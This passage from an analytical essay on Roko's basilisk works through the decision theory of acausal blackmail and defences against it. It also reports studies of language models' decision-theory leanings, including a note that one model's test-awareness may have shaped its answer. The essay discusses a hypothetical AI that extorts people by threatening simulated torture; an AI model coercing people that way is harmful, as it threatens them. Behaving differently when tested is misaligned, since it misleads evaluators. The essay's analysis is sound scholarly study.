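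This may exaggerate how much computation the task needs. Raemon also quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who argues that distant agents would mostly not simulate each other, because they could use short proofs about what the other would agree to, which need far less computation. The programs that cooperate by Löb's theorem work this way. One anxious reader found proofs more frightening than simulations, presumably because a human brain might be able to manage a few lines of logic. One could also argue that most of a superintelligence's mind has nothing to do with whether it punishes donors, so a person need only understand the small part that makes that decision.

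But a short proof needs true premises, and a person has nothing like the complete code those programs reason from. She can follow the argument "punishing would make people donate, so the AI would punish", but she cannot tell whether the AI will act on it or consider it and reject it. To tell, she would need to know which part of the AI's mind decides, and how, and Yudkowsky said people lack that knowledge.

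### How strong a correlation the argument needs

A commenter on Raemon's post doubted that the target needs such strong knowledge. The AI might reason only that torture makes people slightly more likely to cooperate. If cooperation makes the AI more likely to exist, even a slight increase might justify the resources used for torture.

The objection is a serious one, because Newcomb's problem shows that a weak correlation can be enough when the stakes are high. To see how weak, let *t* be the probability that the target complies if the AI would really punish a refusal, and *f* the probability that she complies if it is bluffing. Compliance is worth *G* to the AI, and punishing a refusal costs it *K*. A policy of real punishment is then worth *tG* − (1 − *t*)*K*, and a bluff is worth *fG*. Punishing is better only when

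(*t* − *f*) × *G* > (1 − *t*) × *K*

The threatener from the first section gains 100 if its target complies and loses 10 if it punishes, and the target complies 60 per cent of the time. Punishing every refusal is therefore worth 56 on average. If the target is just as likely to comply with a bluffer, bluffing is worth 60, so the AI should bluff. It should punish only if a bluff would bring compliance less than 56 per cent of the time, which means the gap between *t* and *f* must be more than four percentage points.

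The gap can be far smaller when the stakes are higher. If the threatener gains a million times as much from compliance as it loses by punishing, a gap of one in 2.5 million is enough to break even. The commenter is therefore right that a small correlation could be enough, and the objection that "no human can model a superintelligence accurately" does not by itself refute the argument.

However, if the gap is zero, no stakes are large enough. Newcomb's problem has the same limit. When the sure prize is $1,000, evidential reasoning favours taking one box if the predictor's accuracy is above ½ + $1,000 / (2 × the large prize). This threshold is 99.95 per cent for a large prize of $1,001 and 50.05 per cent for one of $1,000,000. It gets closer to 50 per cent as the prize grows but always stays above it, so if the predictor guesses by tossing a coin, the player has no reason to leave the $1,000,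 however large the other prize is.

The two cases also differ in who does the predicting. In Newcomb's problem, an excellent predictor studies an ordinary person. Roko's AI may be just as good at predicting people, but *t* − *f* depends on how well people predict the AI. A donor's beliefs about the AI in 2010 came from Roko's post, the comments she read and her own temperament, all of which would have been the same whether or not the eventual machine was going to punish her.

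The gap need not be exactly zero. People can reason about which policies make sense for an AI, and if good arguments lead to true conclusions slightly more often than to false ones, human opinion is slightly sensitive to the truth. But the effect on donations could go either way. Roko took the threat seriously and concluded that people should not build the AI. If donors who correctly predict a punishing AI are more likely to oppose it than to fund it, *t* is smaller than *f*, and a policy of punishment defeats its own purpose. Raising the stakes doesn't help when nobody knows the sign of the correlation, because it increases the possible loss as well as the possible gain.

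To rescue premise 5 in this way, someone would have to show that real punishment raises compliance by more than (1 − *t*) × *K*/*G* above what a bluff would achieve. Neither Roko nor the commenter gives a reason to believe this. If a donor would be equally afraid of a bluffer, her fear gives the AI no reason to punish anyone, even if she thinks there is one chance in 500 that it will punish her and pays because of that. Once she notices this, she should lower her estimate.

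Yudkowsky was less confident than this analysis might suggest. He said he was withholding other obstacles in case his logic had a flaw and somebody repaired it. Nobody can weigh unpublished arguments, so the case has to rest on the two he published.

His second obstacle also protects only humans. Another commenter agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried that future advanced AIs might understand one another well enough for threats between them to be real.

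### A benevolent AI and a punished copy

Roko's AI was supposed to pursue CEV, and many people's first reaction, like Yudkowsky's, is that a benevolent machine would not torture anyone. CEV is supposed to reflect human values, and most people regard torture and blackmail as wrong even when they serve a good purpose.

The obvious reply is the utilitarian calculation in the previous section, in which the AI saves 150 lives for every person it punishes. But that reply applies only to a utilitarian AI, so Roko also needed to show that humanity's extrapolated wishes would be utilitarian in this way, which he did not do. Even if he had, an AI that cares about the people it punishes must count their suffering as part of *K*, which gives it an unusually strong reason to bluff rather than punish.

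The objection works well against Roko's own version, and it also undermines his case against CEV. It fails against an AI with other goals, which is the main reason later writers usually don't assume the AI is benevolent. The section "Versions that change the threatener or the target" covers the versions they use instead.

A different objection concerns people who die before the AI arrives. The AI cannot punish them, so it would have to make a copy of each and punish that. Even if it can recover enough information to do so, which was the earlier doubt about premise 3, the donor may still not care. She will never feel what the copy feels, and on many views of personal identity the copy is another person with her memories.

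If she doesn't care, the threat will not change her behaviour, so *t* and *f* are equal. An AI that understood her attitude would have no reason to make the copy, because it would gain nothing by doing so. The objection therefore leads back to the problem of follow-through.

How much this objection helps depends on the person. Someone who thinks an exact copy of her would be her has as much reason to fear the punishment as if she were going to live to see it. Someone who rejects that view might still be horrified that a person would suffer because of what she did. She might also wonder whether she is already the copy, a separate argument that a later section covers. The objection also doesn't help people who expect to be alive when the AI is built.

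### The advice not to think about it

The calculation above gives some support to Yudkowsky's 2010 warning not to think in detail about superintelligent blackmailers. Someone who has never thought about the AI cannot respond to its threats, so for her *t* and *f* are equal. If she could somehow learn enough about the AI to tell a commitment from a bluff, she would create the difference between *t* and *f* that the AI needs. On this view, her ignorance protects her, and she would be foolish to give it up.

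If the advice is right, it covers explanations as well as idle worrying, because explaining why one version of the threat fails could show somebody how to build a better one. Yudkowsky accepted this consequence in 2014, when he said that experts on dangerous ideas should never discuss them, even to explain why a particular proposal doesn't work, and that he was writing his own explanation with some reluctance. But if experts stay silent, people have to take it on trust that the threat fails, and the history of the ban shows that this can go badly.

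Raemon presents the advice as a dilemma. Either acausal trade is risky and thinking about it is dangerous, so people shouldn't, or it isn't risky and worrying about it is mostly a waste of time. This leaves out a possibility that Raemon lists earlier in the post, that extortion is likely but people can do something practical to prevent it. In that case, some thinking would be worth the risk. The best candidate for a practical step is a firm policy of never giving in, which the next section discusses, and a person has to think about threats at least a little to adopt it.

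The bigger difficulty is that the advice comes too late for most people who look for it. One reader replied to Raemon after thinking about the subject for about ten months. The reader already agreed that it was sensible to ignore such ideas, but was afraid of having thought about them in too much detail, despite having only imagined an AI, an alien or a human "in a kind of general way".

Telling readers to stop thinking about the threat cannot answer that fear, since the advice implies that the damage comes from thoughts they have already had. If those thoughts did create a motive for punishment, stopping now would not clearly remove it. An updateless AI might even prefer a policy of punishing people who deliberately stopped thinking about the threat, because otherwise everyone who understood it could escape that way.

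The claim about knowledge should reassure such a reader. Imagining an AI in general terms for ten months brings nobody closer to having its code, so the reader has not reached the level of detail at which a threat could work. This reassurance doesn't require the reader to stop thinking or to regret having started. But if it is sound, the advice is hardly necessary as protection against superintelligences, because people could not think in enough detail even if they ignored it.

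The advice may still be good for an ordinary reason. According to Raemon, LessWrong's moderators hear about once a month from a new user worried about acausal extortion, and explanations rarely satisfy these users, who tend to come back with a case nobody has specifically addressed. Raemon thinks many are caught in a loop of anxiety and would do better with sleep, exercise, friends or a therapist than with more decision theory, but admits not knowing what works in practice.

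### Which decision theory AI systems favour

Premise 5 needs an AI that chooses updatelessly or has bound itself, so it might be useful to ask existing AI systems how they make decisions. Researchers have put such questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it contains 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, and 130 attitude questions with no correct answer, such as whether the model itself recommends taking one box.

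Models have become very good at the first kind of question. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98 per cent of such questions correctly. Models that do well on them also tend to favour EDT over CDT on the attitude questions. The 2024 study found this pattern, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reproduces it with newer models. Models also agree with EDT more when they spend more computation on their answers. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, used a different set of 64 problems and found 84 per cent support for EDT across 15 models. Those models answered 94 per cent of its questions about EDT correctly but only 49 per cent of its questions about CDT, so part of their apparent preference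 for EDT may come from misunderstanding CDT.

A preference for EDT would not support premise 5 anyway, because a follower of EDT who has already seen a refusal has no reason to punish it. The important question is whether a model favours updateless choice, which DTBench barely measures. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), a review of another Anthropic model's system card, members of the DTBench team said that EDT and functional decision theory agree on almost all of its questions. Only a few, such as Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, separate EDT from the updateless theories.

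Recent models show some signs of leaning towards functional decision theory. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had worked out what that theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that the theory agreed with EDT and chose the answer both favoured. In the other 12, it concluded that the two disagreed, and it sided with functional decision theory in 10 of those. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* (2026) reports an informal test that also suggests this leaning. All seven models it covers took one box in Newcomb's problem, and the six that answered the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke, the combination functional decision theory recommends.

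In one of Anthropic's transcripts, Mythos 5 considers a blackmail case. A perfect predictor knows whether an agent faces a scandal that would cost her $150 million. It sends her a letter asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and she will pay, or there is a scandal and she will refuse. EDT recommends paying, because paying would be good news about the scandal. CDT and functional decision theory recommend refusing, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Mythos 5 refused. But in its reasoning it also named the problem, recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares had argued for refusing, and noted that the "expected answer" was no. A student who had read their paper could have given the same answer without being disposed to refuse real blackmail. Anthropic adds that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its answer.

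The answers also vary between problems with the same structure. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025) mentions pilot results in which models were less likely to cooperate with a twin than to take one box. In the seven-model test, two models switched to taking both boxes when the large prize was cut to $1,001. A third, Grok, calculated that taking both was now worth about $20 more but still took one.

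Training can shift these attitudes too. Many training methods reinforce whatever actions cause a high reward, and some researchers expect this to push models towards CDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes a direct test in which copies of the model Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas. The experimenters scored each answer by its average result against the others in its group, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. Defectors always score at least the average and cooperators never exceed it, so the model learned to defect, although every copy would have scored higher if all had cooperated.

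The effect spread to abstract questions. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, and on DTBench a net 32 per cent or so of the answers that had agreed only with EDT changed to agreeing only with CDT. The experiment was small and artificial, and the experimenters don't know how large the effect would be in ordinary training. But any AI capable of carrying out Roko's threat would have gone through a great deal of training that today's models have not, so the answers of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 in the same study, are weak evidence about which theory it would favour.

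Even a single model's stated view can depend on how the question is worded. Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a twin was irrational before training, but it agreed in 18 of 20 trials afterwards. When the trained model was asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, however, it answered no all 20 times, usually after concluding that cooperation is rational.

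## The defence that a rational agent refuses all blackmail

A target may be able to remove the threatener's motive by refusing all blackmail. If a threatener threatens only people it expects to give in, someone who would never give in has nothing to fear from it. Yudkowsky had this in mind in July 2010, when he told Roko that the obvious solution was to ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail.

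This defence concedes more to Roko than the objection about wasted effort does. It allows that the AI might choose updatelessly and might be able to follow through. It also relies on premise 4, because it works only if the AI's decision to punish someone depends on whether that person would give in. If it does, premise 5 is false for anyone who would not give in.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the defence with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the target within 24 hours can stop it. She wants the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions of the target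 are perfect. The target then receives a letter explaining all this.

| Theory the target follows | Loss she expects if she pays | Loss she expects if she refuses | Decision | What she actually loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pays | $1,000 |
| EDT | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pays | $1,000 |
| Functional decision theory | $1,000 | $0 | Refuses | $0 |

A follower of CDT pays because the program is already running and only her payment will stop it. A follower of EDT also pays, because she would much rather learn that she had lost $1,000 than $1 million. In the case of the scandal letter, EDT recommended paying but CDT did not, because the payment had no effect on the scandal. Here the payment prevents the damage, so both theories recommend it. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she starts the program.

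A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) compares what would happen if her decision function output "pay" or "refuse" on reading such a letter. A blackmailer who foresaw "pay" would have started the program, and the target would lose $1,000, while one who foresaw "refuse" would have left the program alone. The follower of FDT therefore refuses, so she never receives the letter. Before the blackmailer made her prediction, even followers of CDT and EDT would have paid to bind themselves to refuse.

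The result changes if the blackmailer makes mistakes often enough. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of the people who would refuse. Someone who would refuse then has an expected loss of $900 (0.0009 × $1,000,000), while someone who would pay loses $1,000 every time. Functional decision theory still recommends refusing, even to a target who is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. The two losses are equal at an error rate of 0.1 per cent. Above that rate the theory recommends paying, so even the theory that people usually cite for this defence does not recommend refusing all blackmail. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 per cent as a rate at which the agent pays, presumably a misprint for 0.11.)

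The defence also depends on how the blackmailer makes her predictions. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) points out that a predictor in Newcomb's problem might not model anybody's reasoning and might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading of functional decision theory, her forecasts are then just a statistical regularity, like the link between smoking and the lesion, and the agent should take both boxes. By the same logic, the theory would recommend paying a blackmailer who chose her targets by nationality.

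Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, replied that there might be a reason behind the regularity. For example, perhaps 10 per cent of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it affects how they choose. If an agent who had read it chose differently, the other readers might too. But Demski accepted that this link would be much weaker and might not be enough to change the prediction. Refusing therefore protects a target only if the threatener bases its predictions on how she reasons.

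### When a threat is worth making

The blackmailer in this case has an unusually strong reason to be cautious, because publication would hurt her as much as her target. A simple model illustrates how much depends on that harm to her. Its numbers are chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose a threatener gains *g* when a target complies, loses *k* when it punishes a refusal, and always follows through. If the target complies with probability *p*, a threat is worth making only when *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *k*, or *p* is greater than *k*/(*g* + *k*). With *g* = 10 and *k* = 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so the threatener gains overall if fewer than ten targets refuse for each one who complies. In mechanical blackmail, *g* is $1,000 and *k* is $1,000,000, so the threshold is 99.9 per cent and a very slight doubt about payment would deter the blackmailer.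 For a benevolent AI that considered the punishment as bad as the extra donation was good, the threshold would be one half.

Now suppose that the threatener has to guess who would comply, and that it guesses correctly 99 per cent of the time for compliers and refusers alike. In a population of 991,000, of whom 1,000 would comply, it identifies 990 of the compliers and mistakes 9,900 of the 990,000 refusers for compliers. If it threatens everyone who looks like a complier, it gains 990 × 10 = 9,900 and loses 9,900 × 1 = 9,900, so it breaks even.

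The compliers in this example make up about 0.1 per cent of the population. If there are any more of them, a blackmailer gains by threatening everyone who looks like one, even though almost everybody refuses and ten out of eleven threats fail. In this model, refusal would have to be very nearly universal to end blackmail, though the defence is sometimes stated as though a general habit of refusing would be enough.

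For an individual, the value of refusing depends on how often the threatener misreads her. If that happens 1 per cent of the time, a complier faces a threat 99 per cent of the time and then suffers the loss from complying, *c*. A refuser faces a threat only 1 per cent of the time, but she then suffers the punishment, *h*. Refusing is the worse policy on average when 0.01 × *h* is greater than 0.99 × *c*, that is, when the punishment is more than 99 times as bad as complying.

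Both figures change with the threatener's accuracy:

| Accuracy of prediction | Share of compliers that makes threats worthwhile | Punishment at which refusing costs more than complying |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 9 times the cost of complying |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 times |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 999 times |
| 99.9999% | 0.00001% | 999,999 times |

A better predictor can profit even when fewer people comply, but it also leaves refusers alone more reliably. A superintelligence that judged people almost perfectly would therefore be less dangerous to a committed refuser than a mediocre one. However, at any fixed accuracy, a severe enough punishment makes refusing the worse policy. Prolonged torture might easily be more than 99 times as bad as losing one's disposable income. If there is no limit to how bad a punishment can be, no accuracy short of perfection guarantees that refusing is the better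 policy. This problem is taken up in the later discussion of consequentialism.

The threatener may not be able to make the punishment as severe as it likes. If a punishment ten times as bad for the victim is also ten times as bad for the threatener to carry out, *k* rises from 1 to 10, and the share of compliers it needs at 99 per cent accuracy rises from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. That would restrain an AI that cared about the people it was hurting, but not one that lost almost nothing by running a torture simulation.

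Refusing is easier to justify when the extortion is acausal. A victim of ordinary blackmail pays only if she receives a threat, but somebody who gives in to Roko's argument is certain to lose the payment, *c*, without knowing whether any such AI will exist. At Roko's rough figure of 1 in 500, the punishment would have to be more than 500 times as bad as the payment for paying to make sense. If the AI punishes only the 1 per cent of refusers it misreads, that multiple rises to 50,000.

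Roko's AI would already know that the target had kept her money, so "misreading" her would mean misjudging whether she belongs among the people a threat could have persuaded. An updateless AI might still punish a refuser it had placed in that group.

The figures all assume that the threatener chooses its targets by how it expects them to respond. If it threatens everyone, refusing gives an agent no protection, and she has to weigh the whole punishment against the burden of complying. The figures also assume that the threatener always follows through, so one that sometimes lets refusers off, or is bluffing, is less dangerous to them than the table suggests.

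The model also assumes that one person's policy has no effect on anybody else's. Someone who follows a logical decision theory might reject that assumption. If nearly everyone who understands the argument reasons about it as she does, they will refuse if she does, and together they might bring the share of people who comply below 0.1 per cent. No threat would then be worth making, however severe the punishment. But people who have read about the basilisk do not reason nearly enough alike to bring the share that low.

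### Committing after the prediction

Refusing protects a target only if the threatener predicts it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a paper on how an advanced AI ought to make decisions, examines a blackmailed AI that has grown rich on the stock market and whose decision to refuse comes too late.

In the first version of the case, counterfactual blackmail, a researcher obtains the AI's source code and has a virus that would crash the market, costing the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once the researcher releases the virus, the AI can prevent the damage only by paying $100 million within a day. As in mechanical blackmail, the researcher releases the virus only when confident of payment. An AI that follows CDT will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, and the researcher can tell this from the code.

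Soares and Fallenstein describe a partial remedy, a variant of CDT in which the agent chooses among whole policies, as an updateless agent does. This agent refuses to pay because the researcher responds to its policy, so "refuse if the virus appears" is a better policy than "pay if the virus appears".

Retro blackmail is designed to defeat this remedy. The researcher now has a copy of the AI's original source code. After the theft, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the AI can modify itself to be incapable of paying. The researcher knows this and works out from the original code whether the AI will do so.

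An AI that follows CDT will decline the modification. It reasons that the researcher is studying a copy, whose behaviour it can't now affect. If the copy would commit itself to refusing, the researcher will leave the AI alone whether or not the AI modifies itself. If the copy wouldn't, the researcher will release the virus, and the AI will be better off if it can still pay. On this reasoning the modification never helps and may cost $50 million. An AI that was sure its copy would decline the modification might spend $49 million to avoid having it installed. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

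Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent that starts out with CDT and can rewrite itself will repair its behaviour for predictions made from its repaired code, because the repair causes those predictions, but has no reason to do so for predictions based on an earlier copy. Choosing among policies doesn't help if the agent compares them by their causal effects. To fix this, the agent has to recognise that the copy is running the same reasoning and will reach the same conclusion about the modification, a step that logical decision theories add.

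A person who reads Roko's argument and only then resolves never to give in has also committed herself late. Whether she is in the same position as the AI depends on what the threatener knows about her. An AI built decades from now would judge her mainly from records of her life, including what she did after making the resolution. Her resolution can therefore cause it to see her as a refuser, so even a follower of CDT has a reason to make one. Her situation is much closer to the first version of the case than to retro blackmail.

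Her position would be worse against a distant threatener that had worked out her whole life from an earlier state of her world, which would be equivalent to having her original code. If she followed CDT, she would then see no point in resolving to refuse. If she followed a logical decision theory, she would reason that an accurate model of her also reads the argument and resolves to refuse, so her resolution works even though it came late. Her earlier thoughts, even months of fear, matter only if they lead the threatener to misjudge her.

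A resolution has other weaknesses. A person cannot rewrite her own code to make it binding, and a good predictor would notice if her resolve was likely to fail under pressure. The threatener also has a motive to ignore late resolutions, since otherwise people could escape as easily as by deciding to stop thinking about the threat. But ignoring them means punishing people who will not give in, which leaves the threatener worse off. Whether this policy is worthwhile for the threatener depends partly on which side commits itself first. The section on proposals for resisting extortion describes this contest.

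### Whether it is rational to refuse once the threat has arrived

Yudkowsky and Soares expect readers to resist the idea that someone who has actually received a blackmail letter should refuse to pay. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, does. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can keep a ruinous secret hidden by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. The victim is certain she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing cannot deter anybody. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. People who refuse may seldom receive such letters, he argues, but she has already received one and can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

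One commenter replied that functional decision theory does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000 and the demand is $1, the theory recommends refusing only when the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in 100,000 people who would refuse. Schwarz accepted that the answer depends on the error rate. But a blackmailer could have an error rate below that threshold, and the theory would then recommend that a victim who had received the letter choose ruin over losing a dollar.

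As with the transparent boxes, the two sides mostly agree about the payoffs and disagree about which comparison matters. Schwarz grants that people known to refuse may do better over their whole lives, and that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would care about this. But he thinks it is better to judge a decision theory by how well its followers do across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about. He admits he cannot prove this to someone who prefers the other test.

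MacAskill makes a similar objection with a more extreme case. Someone has to take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she expected the chooser to take the right one. If she had expected the chooser to take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The chooser is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her behaviour again.

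This closely resembles mechanical blackmail, except that nobody benefits from the $100. The bomb is there only for people who would pay to avoid it, so functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, even to someone who can see the bomb and knows that the predictor must have made a mistake. MacAskill thinks this breaks a rule that any decision theory should respect: someone who is certain what each of her options will lead to should choose the one with the best result.

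Demski replies that the case has to be judged by the probabilities that define it. By those probabilities, a person disposed to take the left box almost always finds no bomb and saves $100. One who does see a bomb is like a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, and her loss doesn't show that the bet was unwise. Demski adds that anyone who describes a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to face it, and that a theory should be judged by how its followers do over that whole process.

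The comparison with the gambler is only partly convincing. A gambler chooses before she knows the result and has no further choice afterwards, but the person looking at the bomb can still take the other box. Treating that person as having already placed the bet assumes that her choice now should match the policy that looked best earlier, which MacAskill denies.

Another commenter on MacAskill's essay thought the case showed a problem for human beings. Suppose the predictor simulates the chooser, and the simulated chooser also sees a bomb. The real chooser then can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is purely selfish, she may reason that a simulation will end as soon as it has chosen, so its choice makes no difference to it, whereas the real person will burn if she takes the left-hand box. She therefore takes the right-hand one. Updateless decision theory cannot represent this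 kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter didn't consider this a defect in a theory for AIs, since their designers need not give them such selfish values.

Somebody else pointed out that the same selfish person would have wanted to commit herself to the left box before she opened her eyes. That is true, but she didn't, and people have no reliable way to do so. This is awkward for the defence, because an AI might be built to keep to its policies whatever it observes, but a human target has to rely on willpower while imagining the consequences for herself.

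Philosophers who think that giving in to blackmail is rational can still recommend being someone who refuses. MacAskill distinguishes between which act is right and what sort of person to be. Being someone who refuses blackmail can be best, since others may be able to tell and leave her alone, even though refusing is the wrong act once the threat has been made. Moral philosophers say similar things about utilitarianism, whose followers may do more good if they keep their promises without calculating each time.

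Schwarz suggests giving the agent different desires instead. A victim so proud that she would rather be ruined than submit will refuse under ordinary CDT. Blackmailers who know this will leave her alone, just as they would a follower of functional decision theory. Schwarz thinks evolution may have given people pride and a taste for revenge partly for this reason. The commenter who brought up fallible blackmailers objected that this solves a problem of strategy by changing the agent's goals, and gives up any standard for comparing decision theories. But for someone who only wants blackmailers to leave her alone, it hardly matters whether her desires or her decision theory makes her refuse.

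Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the strangeness of their advice matters, because a large enough departure from what people consider rational could be evidence that a theory will do badly in some fair test nobody has thought of yet. They also answer the charge that their agent is deluded about controlling the past. In a deterministic world, a follower of CDT could only ever have taken one of her options, yet she decides by imagining that she takes each one. They think that imagining a different output from one's decision function is no worse.

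These objections are strongest when the victim knows that a threat exists and is aimed at her. But a person thinking about the basilisk doesn't know whether the AI will exist, or whether it would count her among the people worth threatening. She is roughly like someone who has heard that blackmailers exist and is deciding how she would respond to one. Schwarz, MacAskill, and Yudkowsky and Soares can all agree that at that stage it is usually better to be someone who refuses, at least if good predictors choose the targets. They would disagree again if she learned that the AI had already decided to punish her.

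### The missing proof

Yudkowsky said in 2010 that nobody had proved within timeless decision theory that agents should ignore blackmail. The later defences of refusing do not supply that proof. Demski says that updateless decision theory is optimal, meaning that its followers get the highest expected value as judged by their own initial probabilities. He notes that this claim covers single-player games but not games with several players.

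Mechanical blackmail counts as a single-player game because the blackmailer predicts what the target will do and reacts by a fixed rule. A real threatener might choose its policy as carefully as the target does. Suppose it threatens everyone and always follows through, whatever it predicts. The target's best response is then to pay, as long as the punishment is worse than the payment. If the target will pay, the threatener has no reason to change its policy.

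But if the target will refuse regardless, the threatener's best response is not to threaten her, and she then has no reason to start complying. Both pairs of policies are equilibria, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its policy alone, but only the first involves extortion. A general proof would have to show why rational agents end up in the second. The target's preference for the second is not enough, since the threatener prefers the first.

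Yudkowsky and Soares make the more limited claim that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which it loses, but they also have no precise definition of fairness. One difficulty is that a game can punish anyone who acts as a particular agent would. Its rules mention only actions, but that agent always loses and others may win. MacAskill considers the claim weak without a definition of fair problems.

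Levinstein and Soares (2020) have since published a peer-reviewed version of the case for functional decision theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which uses new counterexamples to CDT and EDT. In one of them, the best act is causally dominated, meaning that some other act looks better by causal reasoning whatever the state of the world. These examples support the theory as an account of how one agent should choose, but they do not settle what happens when the threatener is also choosing a policy. No general proof that such agents end up without blackmail seems to have appeared since.

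## The defence that rival threats cancel out

Someone who doubts her own willpower may prefer a defence that doesn't depend on it. Suppose one possible AI would punish people who had not helped to build it, and another would punish people who had. Helping protects her from the first AI but exposes her to the second. If the two are equally likely, she gains nothing by helping.

Someone who uses this defence can grant premises 1 to 5 for both machines, but denies that the target can lower her overall risk by complying. Philosophers developed the idea while arguing about Pascal's wager, and most of what they found also applies to AIs.

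### Pascal's wager and the many gods

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God*, Pascal treated the reward of heaven as infinite. An infinite reward multiplied by any finite probability above zero is still infinite, which is more than anything an unbeliever could enjoy on earth.

Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason in the same way. If a god who rewards only Muslims is also possible, Islam has infinite expected value too, so the wager gives no reason to prefer one religion to another. The wager still counts against unbelief, so critics add a god who prefers sceptics. One candidate, the "Professor's God", rewards people who humbly withhold belief when the evidence is poor and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a "perverse master" who might punish people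 who wager for him.

With infinite rewards, even a tiny probability of a god who rewards unbelief gives unbelief infinite expected value too. The philosopher Craig Duncan thinks this objection is too easy. In his 2018 chapter *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, he imagines a choice between two lottery tickets. In each lottery, someone draws a marble from an urn holding 999,999 black marbles and one white one. One ticket wins on black and the other on white. Anybody would choose the first. But if the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected value, and the calculation no longer favours either.

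Duncan avoids this absurd result by giving heaven a finite value *H*, as large as one likes. Christian belief is then a better bet than unbelief only when

*p*(Christian) − *p*(sceptic) > *f* / *H*

The two probabilities are those of a god who saves only Christians and a god who saves only sceptics, and *f* is a modest number covering the worldly gains and losses. Because *H* is enormous, *f*/*H* is practically zero, so the choice depends on which god is more probable. The mere possibility of a god who saves only sceptics is therefore not enough to defeat the wager.

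Duncan argues that the objection succeeds anyway. Pascal was addressing people who lacked good evidence that God exists, and such people also lack good evidence about what God would reward. Christianity has scripture in its favour and the sceptics' god has none, but Duncan gives reasons to distrust the Gospels, including their inconsistencies and the decades that passed before anyone wrote them down. He concludes that a responsible person should not consider the Christian god more likely than the sceptics' god. A reader who trusts the Gospels more than he does can reject that conclusion.

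### Two AIs with opposite demands

The same comparison works for AIs. Suppose that helping an AI into existence lowers a person's well-being by 1 unit, and that either punishment would be as bad as losing 10,000 units. The first row of the table uses Roko's rough probability of 1 in 500 and leaves out any rival.

| Chance of an AI that punishes people who did not help | Chance of an AI that punishes people who did | Expected loss if she helps | Expected loss if she does not |
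|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 1 | 20 |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 21 | 20 |
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 19 | 20 |

Without a rival, helping is much safer than refusing. If a rival is equally likely, the two threats cancel and only the burden of helping remains, so refusing is better. But if the rival is only nine-tenths as likely, helping is better again.

Helping is the better choice when the difference between the two probabilities is greater than the loss from helping divided by the loss from being punished. Here the threshold is 0.01 percentage points. If the punishment were a hundred times worse, a difference of one in a million would be enough. So pointing out that rival AIs are possible, or even about as likely, does little to support the defence. Anyone using it has to show that people cannot tell which of the two is even slightly more likely.

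### Why the difference is so hard to judge

A person who gives money to a particular organisation or works on a particular method makes some future AIs more likely and others less likely, so nobody can help "AI" in general. If the AIs she made more likely would want to reward her, the ones she made less likely would have as much reason to threaten her.

The versions of the basilisk that people have proposed already conflict. Roko's AI wanted people to spend all their disposable income on reducing existential risk. In many later versions, the AI doesn't care about human beings and only wants to exist. Such an AI might want people to speed up AI development and stop working on safety. Somebody who obeyed both AIs would have to fund safety research and also abandon it.

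The rivals may also respond to each other's threats. If one AI punishes people who ignore it, another has a motive to punish people who give in to the first. One LessWrong user compared giving in to paying Danegeld, the tribute that English rulers paid to Viking raiders, who then came back for more. A person who gives in to the most aggressive threatener shows the others that threats work on her. This is a reason to think helping is slightly riskier than refusing, although nobody could quantify the difference.

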